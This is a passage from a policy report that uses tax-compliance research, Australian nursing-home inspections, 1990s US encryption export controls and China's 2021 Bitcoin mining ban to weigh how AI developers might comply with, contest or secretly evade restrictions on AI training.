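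Murphy (2016), in *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice*, followed tax offenders over time and surveyed people who had recently dealt with the police. Fair treatment reduced resistant defiance over time but not dismissive defiance. If AI developers react in the same way, a regulator that behaves fairly could calm the firms that are suing it without winning back those that have disengaged. However, fair treatment improved compliance about as much among people high in either kind of defiance as among less defiant people, so it may change what disengaged people do without changing how they feel. Murphy relied on people's own reports of their compliance, which are especially weak evidence when some of them may be hiding income.

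One person can also hold several postures at once. Tan and Braithwaite (2018), in *Motivations for Tax Compliance*, found that small-business owners in New Zealand cooperated with the tax authority in some circumstances and defied it in others. An AI company could likewise give evidence at a regulator's hearings while its lawyers looked for gaps in the rules.

Other studies of taxpayers mostly find that fairness matters, but their findings differ on how much. Murphy, Bradford and Jackson (2016), in *Motivating compliance behavior among offenders*, surveyed 359 tax offenders three times. Fair treatment was associated with better compliance, partly through legitimacy and slightly more through social identity, the sense of belonging to the community that the authority represents. Offenders who thought punishment more likely complied slightly less. Hartner, Rechberger and colleagues (2008), in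 *Procedural Fairness and Tax Compliance*, reanalysed Australian data and found that fair procedure made people less defiant but had only a limited effect on their actual tax behaviour. In a survey of 652 tax offenders, *Procedural justice and affect intensity* found that fair treatment did less to reduce anger and non-compliance among people who react more emotionally to events.

An experiment described on the tax-policy site Austaxpolicy asked 389 American taxpayers to predict whether an imaginary man would declare cash income that was easy to hide. Participants read that the tax authority had treated him either fairly or unfairly the year before. They thought him more likely to declare the money if the authority's procedures had been fair, and also if his tax bill had been fair compared with other people's. Both effects were between small and medium in size and worked through how legitimate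 the authority seemed. They were also almost equal, which does not fit Tyler's claim that procedure matters more than outcome. But the participants were predicting someone else's behavior and had no money at stake.

An earlier experiment (Worsham, 1996) found that people did not cheat more after a tax authority treated them unfairly, but people who learned that it had treated someone else unfairly said they would cheat more. If AI developers react similarly, mishandling a case against one laboratory could affect how the others behave.

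### Inspections of nursing homes

The tax studies rely heavily on self-reports. Research on Australian nursing homes instead used inspectors' records and looked at whole organisations. In 1987 the federal government took over nursing home inspections from the states and set 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety. Teams of at least two inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in a home and rated it on every standard. Independent inspectors gave very similar ratings to the same homes.

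The criminologists John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of nursing homes for *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991) and compared their answers with the homes' compliance. They found partial evidence that executives comply better when they expect inspectors to detect violations. They found no evidence that the likelihood or severity of punishment matters, even though the government could cut off all of a home's funding. Threats worked no better on owners, profit-making homes or executives with little belief in the law, although these groups might seem the most likely to respond. These findings favour spending on inspectors over raising fines, at least where the temptation to break a rule is modest.

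Fairness did little better. In *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) tested whether homes improved more when their executives thought the process was fair. Inspectors returned to 341 of the homes, mostly after 18 to 20 months. The researchers asked executives about six aspects of fairness: neutrality, respect, a way to correct errors, consistency between homes, accurate ratings, and control, meaning a chance to put the home's case and influence the ratings. The final analysis covered only 192 of the homes because many had changed executives or had missing data.

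Executives who thought the process fair were more satisfied with it, with a correlation of 0.54 between a combined measure of fairness and satisfaction. But neither that measure nor fear of punishment significantly predicted whether a home's compliance improved. When Makkai and Braithwaite tested the six aspects of fairness separately, only control predicted improvement. Testing six aspects makes a chance result more likely, but they had expected control to matter most, and it is central to Thibaut and Walker's original theory of fair procedure. Executives who argued well may also have got better ratings as a result, though the close agreement between independent inspectors makes this explanation less likely.

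The study may also have understated the effects of unfairness because there was little of it. On average, executives agreed with the inspectors on 28.5 of the 31 ratings, and few complained of bias. An AI regulator enforcing a ban could expect much more hostility.

The inspectors' manner also seems to have mattered. Homes improved more when inspectors regularly praised good work. Another comparison, published in 1994, grouped inspection teams by their attitude to homes that broke the rules. Some teams expressed disapproval but treated the staff with respect, some stigmatised them, and some were tolerant and understanding. Compliance improved significantly after visits from the respectful but disapproving teams and fell after visits from the stigmatising ones. The results for tolerant teams were in between. Respectful disapproval helped only where the home and the team depended on each other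 in some way. The fall in compliance after stigmatising visits is some of the best evidence that a regulator's manner can produce defiance in an organisation, although this defiance was visible enough for inspectors to record.

Resentment can also cause harm that doesn't show up in compliance records. The head of an American nursing-home trade association told Makkai and Braithwaite that administrators who thought a fine unfair would take the money from food or medical supplies. An industry lobbyist had an obvious reason to say this, but a resentful AI company could also pay a fine by cutting its spending on safety.

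An inspector in New Jersey said that nursing homes seldom appealed against a ban on new admissions because they could end it themselves by fixing the problem. Developers would have similar control over a pause on an AI system that lasts only until the system passes a safety test, but not over a permanent prohibition.

### Managers and environmental rules

Nursing-home executives meet their inspectors in person, but companies make many decisions with no official present. Rorie, Simpson and colleagues surveyed American environmental managers and professionals about both situations in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* (2018). Each respondent read up to three short stories about a manager and estimated the chance that they would do the same. In some stories the manager broke the law by ignoring an official compliance order, mislabelling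 hazardous waste or releasing far more of a toxic substance into a waterway than the permit allowed. In others the manager did more than the law required, by cutting pollution well below the limit or tightening security around stored chemicals.

Respondents were less likely to say they would ignore the compliance order if they believed that people should obey even laws they think wrong, or that the government should leave people alone unless they have done something blameworthy. Neither belief affected whether respondents would dump toxins or mislabel waste. Those who thought regulators should let people defend themselves were more willing to tighten security, but no more willing to cut pollution.

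Rorie and colleagues suggest that fairness and legitimacy matter when managers deal directly with officials, as they do over a compliance order or a security measure. The results fit this explanation but do not test it, because the stories differed in other ways. The survey asked about respondents' general beliefs, not how regulators had treated them. Only about 12% of the people the researchers could reach took part, and few of the many links they tested were significant.

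If the explanation is right, it weakens the case for relying on fair rules to prevent secret AI development. Beliefs about fairness and legitimacy had no detectable effect on dumping toxins or mislabelling waste, which are the acts in the study most like concealment because a company can do them without any contact with the regulator.

Instructions from a superior had a clearer effect. Respondents were more likely to go along with an illegal act if the manager in the story was following a supervisor's request than if the manager was asking an employee to do it. An engineer who respects the regulator may therefore still help hide a training run if the boss asks.

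The survey also produced possible signs of defiance. Respondents were more willing to ignore a compliance order when the company in the story had fired someone for similar conduct, although deterrence should have made them less willing. Rorie and colleagues mention defiance as one explanation for such results but caution that the samples for individual stories were small for the number of factors they tested.

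In ANZSOG's *Why regulators need to get back on the beat* (2023), Valerie and John Braithwaite argue that regulators have moved too far from in-person work and should return to building relationships with the people they oversee. An AI regulator could do this by placing its own staff in laboratories, much as some companies already host outside evaluators. These staff would also be well placed to notice undeclared work, so any improvement in compliance might come from better detection as much as from trust.

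### Why most of the resistance was open

Australian investors fought the Tax Office in court and lobbied politicians partly because there was little they could hide. They had claimed the deductions on their own tax returns, so the Tax Office already knew who they were and how much they had claimed. Nursing homes can't hide from their regulators either, because they can't move their residents in secret. In both cases the authority could see the people who resented it, so open resistance was often the only kind available. The investor who paid tradesmen in cash was able to resist covertly because those payments could be hidden.

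The way researchers find people also makes open resistance look more common than it is. A member of a fighting fund has a cause to promote and may be glad to talk, but someone hiding income has good reason not to. So although these studies show that people with a serious grievance and tens of thousands of dollars at stake often resist in public, they can't show how many others cheated quietly.

A large AI company is about as visible to a regulator as the people in these studies were. A small group that rents computing power under another name has a better chance of avoiding the regulator altogether. It may also have little direct contact with officials, who would then have few chances to influence it by treating it fairly.

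## Encryption software under United States export controls

In the early 1990s an American could write a strong encryption program and sell it anywhere in the country, but needed a State Department licence to send a copy abroad. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users had been armies, diplomats and spies, and the government classed it as a munition.

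Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why the munitions label mattered. For goods with both civilian and military uses, the Commerce Department considered whether foreign suppliers would fill the gap if Americans could not sell. Munitions needed a separate licence for each sale, naming the final customer, and approval could take months. Under munitions law, it also did not matter whether refusing a licence would keep the product from the buyer.

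Officials judged encryption largely by the length of its keys, because each extra bit doubles the work of guessing one. Under a 1992 deal, companies got faster approval for products that used approved methods and keys of no more than 40 bits. At the time, a personal computer could crack a 40-bit key in about a month. The State Department refused most applications to export anything stronger, although it was more lenient with products that protected financial data.

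Many programmers thought these rules were illegitimate. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history that takes the programmers' side, describes their main objections. The first was that the rules restricted free speech. Source code is text, and posting it online counted as exporting it, so the government was deciding what people could publish. The second was privacy, since the limits kept exported encryption weak enough for American intelligence agencies to break. The third was that the rules were futile, because Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the basis of modern encryption in 1976 and foreign companies could use the same mathematics.

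The system also offered little procedural justice. According to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), courts almost never reviewed export decisions. About the only way to get a hearing was to claim that the government had violated a constitutional right.

### PGP and the criminal inquiry

In June 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. His main concern was a Senate bill rather than those rules, according to *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, his statement for a later court case. The bill contained a non-binding resolution that would have forced makers of secure equipment to build in access for the government if it had become binding law. Zimmermann wanted Americans to have strong encryption before it became illegal. The best-known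 act of defiance in this history was therefore partly a response to a domestic ban that never came into force. This fits the experiments in which people resisted restrictions that were only likely and accepted those that were certain.

In *PGP Marks 10 Year Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) recalls missing five mortgage payments while he wrote PGP. He sent the program to two friends. One posted it on Peacenet, a network accessible to political activists worldwide, and the other posted it to a Usenet group, marking it "US only" at Zimmermann's request. The label did not stop the program from spreading abroad, which Zimmermann says he didn't realise at the time. Volunteers from many countries soon offered to help, and in September 1992 he and the volunteers released a second version in about ten languages.

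The US Customs Service then investigated Zimmermann for three years. In November 1994 its officers detained him at an airport near Washington and questioned him without his lawyer. Prosecutors closed the case on 11 January 1996 without charging anyone. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* reports that they gave no reasons and warned people not to interpret the decision as a change of policy. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* quotes Zimmermann's lawyer, who called PGP's release "a political statement" and said that his client had never intentionally exported the program. The "US only" label supports that claim, though a suspect's lawyer would be expected to make it. Zimmermann believes that the investigation made PGP more popular.

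### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed giving the public strong encryption that police could still wiretap. Manufacturers would put a government-designed microchip, the Clipper chip, into telephones. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, half at the Treasury and half at a standards agency. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. The scheme was voluntary, but the government planned to buy enough of the chips to make them the standard.

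The chip faced broad opposition. Kehl and colleagues report that only two of the 320 comments sent to the standards agency were favourable, and that 80% of Americans polled in March 1994 opposed the chip. Twenty-six large computer companies, including Apple and IBM, criticised its economics. The Cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who campaigned for privacy, planned boycotts of AT&T because it had agreed to use the chip. The government adopted the standard anyway in February 1994. Critics had been heard but had not influenced the result. In the Australian nursing homes, influence was the only aspect of fairness that predicted better compliance.

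A few months later Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that a user could disable the police access and still encrypt calls. By 1995 the chip had effectively failed. The government then proposed looser export rules for companies that left their keys with approved private agents. Industry and privacy groups opposed this too, and the European Commission rejected the idea in 1997.

The episode is good evidence that people thought the policy was illegitimate but poor evidence about evasion, because they could defeat it legally by buying something else. They had ordinary reasons to do so, since the chips were expensive, came from a single supplier and might not work with other equipment.

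### Printed books and lawsuits

Books were a gap in the export rules. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing source code printed in the book. The department allowed the book but not the disk. Karn sued, and a judge dismissed the claim in 1996.

In January 1995 MIT Press asked the department to confirm that the rules did not cover a book containing PGP's entire source code. After waiting for a reply, the press wrote again to say it would publish unless it heard back within ten days. It heard nothing and published the book in March, in a typeface that scanners could read easily.

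The company PGP Inc. used the same method in 1997. Gene Hoffman, who worked there at the time, recalls in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020) that he and its lawyers planned to print a new version of its software so that it could legally leave the country. That August, Antonomasia told a cryptography mailing list in *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (1997) that copies had reached Europe, where people scanned them back into computers. This was avoision, and the government knew about the gap in its rules. *Cracking DES*, a 1998 book archived by Packet Storm, explains that the 1996 version of the rules expressly exempted printed material, though officials said they might regulate it later. The book attributes this caution to the constitutional protection of free speech.

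In June 1992, before publishing anything, Berkeley doctoral student Daniel Bernstein sent the State Department the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle and papers explaining it, and asked for permission to publish them (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*). He later sued. In August 1997, federal judge Marilyn Patel ruled that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a demand for official permission before publication (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). She suspended her order while the government appealed.

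In May 1999 an appeal court in California upheld the ruling by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher's opinion described the rules as "a prepublication licensing scheme". On 30 September the court's chief judge, Hug (1999), withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* so that a larger panel could rehear the case. By then the White House had announced that it would drop most of the controls.

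### The relaxation of 1996 to 2000

The government loosened the controls in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | The Commerce Department took over most commercial encryption. Companies could export 56-bit products if they planned for key recovery, a form of key escrow. |
| September 1998 | The White House announced that companies could export 56-bit products without a licence or a key-recovery plan. |
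| September 1999 | The White House announced an end to nearly all limits on retail products, whatever their key length. |
| January 2000 | The new rules took effect, with an exemption for freely published source code. |

A 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to guess as a 40-bit one, so even the first step was substantial. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes controls that remained: official reviews of products before sale, reports after export, and licences for selling strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

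Legislators and software companies, as well as resentful programmers, put pressure on the government. A bill to relax the controls gained 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority. Software companies complained of lost sales, and in 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute predicted that the controls would cost American business between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. Companies had every reason to publicise that forecast. The government was also facing the Bernstein case when it relaxed the controls. These pressures built up together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. But programmers who published code openly and took the government to court probably did more to change the law than they could have by exporting in secret.

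### Weak versions for export

Most large companies disliked the controls but complied with them. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made separate products for foreign customers, with the encryption weakened or removed. Many smaller companies could not afford to make two versions, so they sold the weaker one in the United States as well.

Diffie and Landau conclude that the controls were "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of encryption, in the United States as well as abroad. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales overseas, so it designed products it could export. They write that encryption also spread slowly because it was difficult to build into communication systems and of little use until nearly everyone had it. It is therefore unclear how much of the delay the controls caused.

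This finding and the complaint that the controls were futile can both be true, because they concern different people. A determined foreign buyer could find strong encryption, but most people used whatever came with their computer, and the controls kept that weak. Even weak encryption, if widely used, would have hindered intelligence agencies, because they had to decide within a fraction of a second which messages were worth recording.

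Companies that obeyed the export controls caused security problems that came to light only 15 years after the controls had largely ended. In March 2015 researchers found a flaw they named FREAK in the software that protects web traffic. Some browsers and servers still supported the weak export keys of the 1990s, and an attacker could force a vulnerable browser to use one, break it within hours and steal passwords. The flaw affected connections between Apple or Android devices and at least hundreds of thousands of websites. In May researchers found Logjam, a similar attack on another part of the same system. Kehl and colleagues blame both directly on the division of products into domestic and export versions.

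### How much moved abroad

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries in December 1997. Britain had 139 and Germany 104. At least 167 of the 805 used strong methods, with keys longer than 56 bits. The researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

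Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of this survey. Some of the apparent growth may also have come from better searching. Mexico's total rose from one product to six because the researchers discovered a company founded in 1996, which may already have been selling products during the earlier count. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, both of which had the opposite interest, found that American software still dominated world markets, that some foreign products were weaker than advertised, and that all the major producing countries controlled exports to some extent.

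The availability of foreign encryption products also does not show that American developers moved abroad. The survey did not cover whether any of the products came from Americans who had moved. Its examples mostly concern foreign companies that gained customers because their American rivals faced restrictions. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, began by selling banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Brokat took sales from American companies without any American programmer having to move abroad.

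*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products from 55 countries. Of these, 546 came from outside the United States, led by Germany with 112, Britain with 54, Canada with 47, France with 41 and Sweden with 33. Foreign products made up about 63% of the total, compared with about 41% in December 1997, when the controls were still in force. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different methods and neither was complete. But if the controls had been the main reason for making encryption abroad, the foreign share should have fallen once they ended. The spread of computer science education and the internet probably explains more of the foreign growth than the controls do.

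Nobody knows how many encryption products there would have been without the export controls, so Schneier and colleagues go too far when they say the 1999 survey showed that the controls did nothing to reduce the worldwide availability of encryption. A list of products also counts a program with ten users the same as one with ten million.

Their survey does show how easily encryption development can move between countries. About a third of the foreign products were open source, so anyone could copy and change the code. When the anonymous developers of the encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it in 2014, other programmers continued it in at least three versions, based in France, Germany and Tanzania. The company Silent Circle moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in the same year. Both examples come from long after the main controls ended, so they don't show how programmers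 responded to those controls.

### Why programmers resisted

Many programmers resented the export controls on principle. Zimmermann gave PGP away and fell behind on his mortgage, so quick profit does not explain what he did. Yet the strongest objectors mostly acted in public. Karn, Bernstein and MIT Press all asked for official permission, and Zimmermann put his name on PGP. They wanted to change the law, and a secret export would have given them nothing to argue about in court or in the newspapers.

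They also had little need for secrecy. The controls covered exports, so people could still legally write and use strong encryption within the United States. Once a program was online, anyone abroad could easily copy it, and the authorities could hardly trace who had done so. Some people certainly broke the rules quietly, and they are hard to count, like the Australians who hid income. Many of them may just have wanted a free program that worked.

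Companies provide a better test of whether resentment leads to evasion. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus publicly opposed the government's encryption policy and stood to gain a great deal from selling strong encryption abroad, but they shipped weaker products. They were easy to find and had a lot to lose. PGP Inc. went further than most, but it took legal advice first and used a route that the rules allowed. These companies stayed within the law and lobbied to change it.

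### Comparison with AI models

Some opponents of AI restrictions draw on this history. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, argues that disputes over open-weight AI repeat the encryption fight of the 1990s. The comparison is fairly good for models that already exist. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, people anywhere can copy them, and a later restriction cannot remove the copies. In January 2025 the US government announced licence requirements for exporting the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The requirements exempted models with public weights, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The government cancelled the rule that May.

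Foreign supply is also a problem for American limits on open-weight models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes the policy dispute that followed the Chinese company Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. An article in Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. By 2026 they accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the share elsewhere may be lower. But if the United States restricted its own open-weight models, many users would already have a foreign substitute, as Brokat's customers did.

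The legal arguments transfer less well to model weights. Bernstein's case relied on source code being a form of speech that people write and read, but nobody can read a model's weights as an explanation of anything. Exporting the weights as printed books would also be impractical, because a model with 100 billion parameters would fill 200 million pages at 500 numbers to a page.

The comparison is weakest for training new frontier models. Zimmermann wrote PGP alone in about six months, using published mathematics and an ordinary computer. A frontier model needs a large data centre, specialised chips (which are also under export controls) and a lot of electricity. Zimmermann could not cut off PGP's users once his friends had posted it, but companies that keep their weights private can cut off theirs, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after a US order described in the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access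 to Fable an Export?*.

The encryption controls never forbade making the software, so programmers in the 1990s could work openly and argue about the export rules afterwards. A ban on AI training would also forbid making the technology, and a developer who refused to stop would have to move abroad or hide a large industrial operation.

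## Bitcoin mining in China after the 2021 ban

In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, an industry that depends on warehouses full of specialised chips, and many of the owners moved abroad or hid. Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank, so it relies on miners to add new transactions to a shared public record. Miners compete to do this by having computers guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and whoever finds it first earns new bitcoins. A miner's profit depends on how many guesses it can make per unit of electricity. Chips built only for mining make far more than ordinary computers do, and they use a great deal of power because they run day and night. The number of guesses per second is called the hashrate, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second.

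### From May to September 2021

Some Chinese local governments had courted miners with tax deductions and cheap electricity. But on 21 May 2021, a central government committee chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He called for action against Bitcoin mining and trading. gov.cn's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021) lists this among measures to control financial risk. A few days later, Bloomberg's *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021) reported a second motive: miners' demand for electricity had encouraged illegal coal extraction, which endangered lives and undermined Xi Jinping's environmental goals.

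Local authorities acted first. According to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021), one region proposed tough penalties shortly after opening a platform for the public to report miners. Officials in parts of Sichuan, which has plentiful hydropower, told miners to remove their machines.

A national notice dated 3 September and published on 24 September prohibited new mines, ordered officials to phase out existing ones and barred power companies from supplying them. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) gives the official reasons: mining used a lot of energy, produced high carbon emissions and contributed little to the economy. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) suggests that the ban also served the government's ongoing effort to tighten its control of electronic payments.

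Until a mine closed, it had to pay a surcharge of 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Inner Mongolia raised this to 1 yuan and Sichuan to 2 yuan. Businesses there normally paid 0.6 to 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour in total. Courts also began to treat mining contracts as void, so miners cheated by a host or supplier could no longer sue for lost income. But the notice did not make mining itself a crime for individuals.

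### Where the miners appeared to be

The best-known estimates of where mining took place come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group. Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and share out the winnings, and pool operators can see the internet address of every miner that connects. According to the Centre's *Methodology*, a few pools converted these addresses into totals for each country, which the Centre used to estimate the distribution of the whole network. These pools covered only 32 to 38% of the world's hashrate, and most had once been headquartered in China, which may have made China's share look too large.

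China had about 76% of the world's hashrate in September 2019, when the series begins, and its share was already falling before the crackdown. According to the Centre, that share was 44% in May 2021, 34% in June, zero in July and August, and 22% in September. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) gives the same 2021 figures but dates each one a month earlier.

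The table shows who gained. The 2026 figures come from Luxor, a company that sells services to miners, and are reported in Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). Luxor combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the spread of their software, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Its figures are therefore only roughly comparable with the Centre's, which stop in January 2022.

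| Share of world hashrate | April–May 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 44% | 0% | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | 2% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |

The recorded share of zero for China is almost certainly wrong. A miner can connect through a server in another country, and the pool then records that country as the location. In August 2021, Ireland and Germany together appeared to have about 9% of the world's hashrate. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, found little or no evidence of growing mining in either country and attributed the figures to disguised connections.

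China's sudden return supports the same conclusion. Its reported hashrate went from zero in August to 30.5 EH/s in September. In *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have found or built enough hidden sites in a month, and thinks many had kept running behind foreign connections. The Centre's figures support this, since they imply that the worldwide total rose by only about 16 EH/s that month. At least 14 EH/s of China's apparent comeback was therefore already running in August but attributed to other countries, unless miners elsewhere switched off a similar amount in September.

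Miners who disguise their location can also make a place appear to have more mining than it does. One pool's data showed so much hashrate in the coastal province of Zhejiang that the Centre suspected disguised connections and spread it across other provinces. A miner abroad who connected through a Chinese server would also inflate China's total. The risk of delay discourages miners a little from using distant servers, because a miner whose answer arrives late may lose the reward. The Centre thinks Chinese miners went back to local servers once they felt safe, which would explain why they reappeared on the map.

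### How much stopped, moved and hid

Nobody can disguise the total hashrate, because anyone can estimate it from how quickly the network solves its puzzles. Rauchs reports that it fell by 38% in June 2021. China had about 44% of the hashrate before the ban, so the fall suggests that roughly 38 of those 44 percentage points went offline, at least temporarily. The ban was therefore very effective for a few weeks, and only a small part of Chinese mining can have continued without interruption.

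By the end of 2021, other countries had replaced almost all the mining that China had lost, and the network had nearly returned to its level before the ban. China's 21% share in January 2022, all of it concealed, was about 48% of its share before the ban. That figure would rise to about 59% if all the hashrate that appeared to be in Germany and Ireland that month was actually in China.

The 52% is harder to interpret. Some of it was certainly relocation. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* describes trucks full of machines crossing the border from China, and Kazakh mining companies overwhelmed by calls from owners who wanted space. But a relocated machine and a new American machine that replaced a Chinese one would look the same in these figures. The American share had also doubled in the first half of 2021, mostly before the crackdown could have had much effect,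 so part of its later growth would probably have happened anyway.

*The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains why the total hashrate was likely to recover. Bitcoin's software pays out new coins at a nearly constant rate however many machines compete for them. After 38% of the hashrate disappeared and the software made the puzzles correspondingly easier, each remaining machine could expect to earn about 61% more bitcoin. The ban therefore raised the reward for mining everywhere else, and for anyone in China who ignored it.

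This also made the ban a poor way to reduce worldwide emissions. Nearly all the mining continued somewhere, so even a small rise in emissions per machine would cancel the benefit. The Centre cites research suggesting that Bitcoin's environmental footprint got worse. China did better on its domestic aims, since about half of mining's demand on its power supply had gone.

Kazakhstan initially welcomed the miners. Fortune (2021) reports that its government expected mining to bring in $1.5 billion over five years, but the new arrivals strained the electricity supply. After repeated power cuts, the government raised taxes on miners and pursued those who had not registered. By mid-2026, Kazakhstan was no longer among the ten largest mining countries. AI developers who relocate to escape one government's rules may likewise face restrictions in the country they move to.

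### Mining in China since the ban

Bitcoin mining in China had increased again by 2025. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) estimated the country's hashrate at about 145 EH/s that autumn, or 14% of the world total. Its industry contacts repeatedly named Xinjiang, a thinly populated region in the far west, as the place where brokers were sending machines. Xinjiang has plenty of energy, and power producers far from large cities can struggle to sell all their electricity. There were also rumours of police raids, which TheMinerMag could not confirm.

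In December 2025 miners in Xinjiang switched off as much as 100 EH/s under government scrutiny, according to industry sources quoted in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025). One estimate put this at 400,000 machines or more. Yet Luxor's next estimate for China, reported in Philpot's first update of 2026, was 125 EH/s, only 20 EH/s lower than its previous one. Either the early reports were exaggerated or many of the machines were soon running again, in Xinjiang or elsewhere in China. By June the estimate had fallen to 115 EH/s, which Philpot attributes partly to continued enforcement in Xinjiang. China probably still had more hashrate than before the ban, although newer machines compute many more hashes with the same electricity.

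The central government has not relaxed its position. In February 2026 eight government bodies issued a new notice on virtual currencies. *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考*, by the lawyers 廖 and 夏 (2026), reports that the notice keeps the policy of closing existing mines and forbidding new ones. Conventus Law's *Virtual Currency Business Faces A New Round Of Sweeping Crackdowns* explains that provincial governments are still mainly responsible for carrying out such rules.

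Provinces have different reasons to enforce the ban. Shanghai, which has little electricity to spare, made data-centre operators search their own sites for miners and sign a pledge by June 2022 not to take part in mining. *关于签署不参与虚拟货币"挖矿"行为信用承诺书的通知* (上海市经济信息化委, 2022) threatened operators who broke the pledge with higher electricity prices and damage to their official credit record. In Xinjiang, by contrast, miners were drawing about 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Someone at the local power companies or in local government probably noticed a load that large. Officials also had some history of involvement in mining. *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) reported in November 2021 that the national regulator's main targets included state-owned organisations that were themselves mining.

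### Profit or resentment

Miners had grounds to feel wronged, and many may well have resented their treatment. Local governments had invited them in, and within months the central government had taken away their electricity and their right to enforce contracts. Under a heading about China that uses the word "Defiance", the Centre describes how miners hid but mentions no grievance.

Ordinary business reasons can explain why miners resumed mining despite the ban. Mining chips are useful for almost nothing else, so an owner who obeyed had to ship the machine abroad, sell it while many other owners were selling too, or leave it idle. Owners had already paid for their machines, and switching them back on cost little more than the electricity. *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2022) likewise links the miners' return to the large capacity they had built up before the ban.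 The legal risk was also modest by Chinese standards, since individuals were unlikely to face prison for mining alone.

The later rise and fall of hidden mining in China fits this explanation. It grew in the autumn of 2025, when Bitcoin reached a record price of about $126,000, and shrank as the price halved and officials stepped up enforcement. Resentment of the 2021 ban does not explain why mining grew four years later. Many of the people buying machines in 2025 may not have owned a mine at the time of the ban.

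This evidence doesn't show that miners thought the ban was fair. The best test would be a survey comparing miners who hid with those who complied, although miners who are breaking the rules would be difficult to survey. But hidden mining on this scale needs only cheap power, idle machines and officials who ignore it. Miners would have had almost the same incentive to evade the ban if the government had consulted them for a year before imposing it.

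### Comparison with AI training

Bitcoin mining and AI training both need specialised chips and a lot of electricity, but mining is much easier to split up. Each machine makes its guesses independently and exchanges very little data with its pool, so an owner can divide a large mine among dozens of small sites with ordinary internet connections. The Centre names small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity as two of the main ways Chinese miners avoided detection. Training a frontier model, by contrast, requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so companies have favoured large clusters with very fast links between chips.

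Mining also copes better than AI facilities with an unreliable power supply. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, told Philpot that miners can power down instantly when electricity is short, which AI facilities cannot yet do. A miner can therefore run on whatever surplus electricity a remote power plant has, while a secret training cluster would need a large and steady supply.

If AI training were banned, a company with a warehouse of AI chips could use them to run existing models or rent them out for other legal work. It would lose less by complying than a Bitcoin miner did, so it would have less reason to hide. A ban that covered nearly every use of the chips would take away those alternatives.

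Xinjiang should worry an AI regulator more than any other part of this history, because miners there used large amounts of electricity for months or years despite a national ban. They may have spread their machines over many sites, but local officials who tolerate a mine for the sake of electricity sales might tolerate a data centre for the same reason. A secret training run would also be harder to measure afterwards. Researchers noticed that mining had resumed in China because miners connect to shared pools, whose operators can see their internet addresses. A laboratory training a model in secret would not need to connect to anything similar.

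## Genetic research: moratoria that scientists kept and broke

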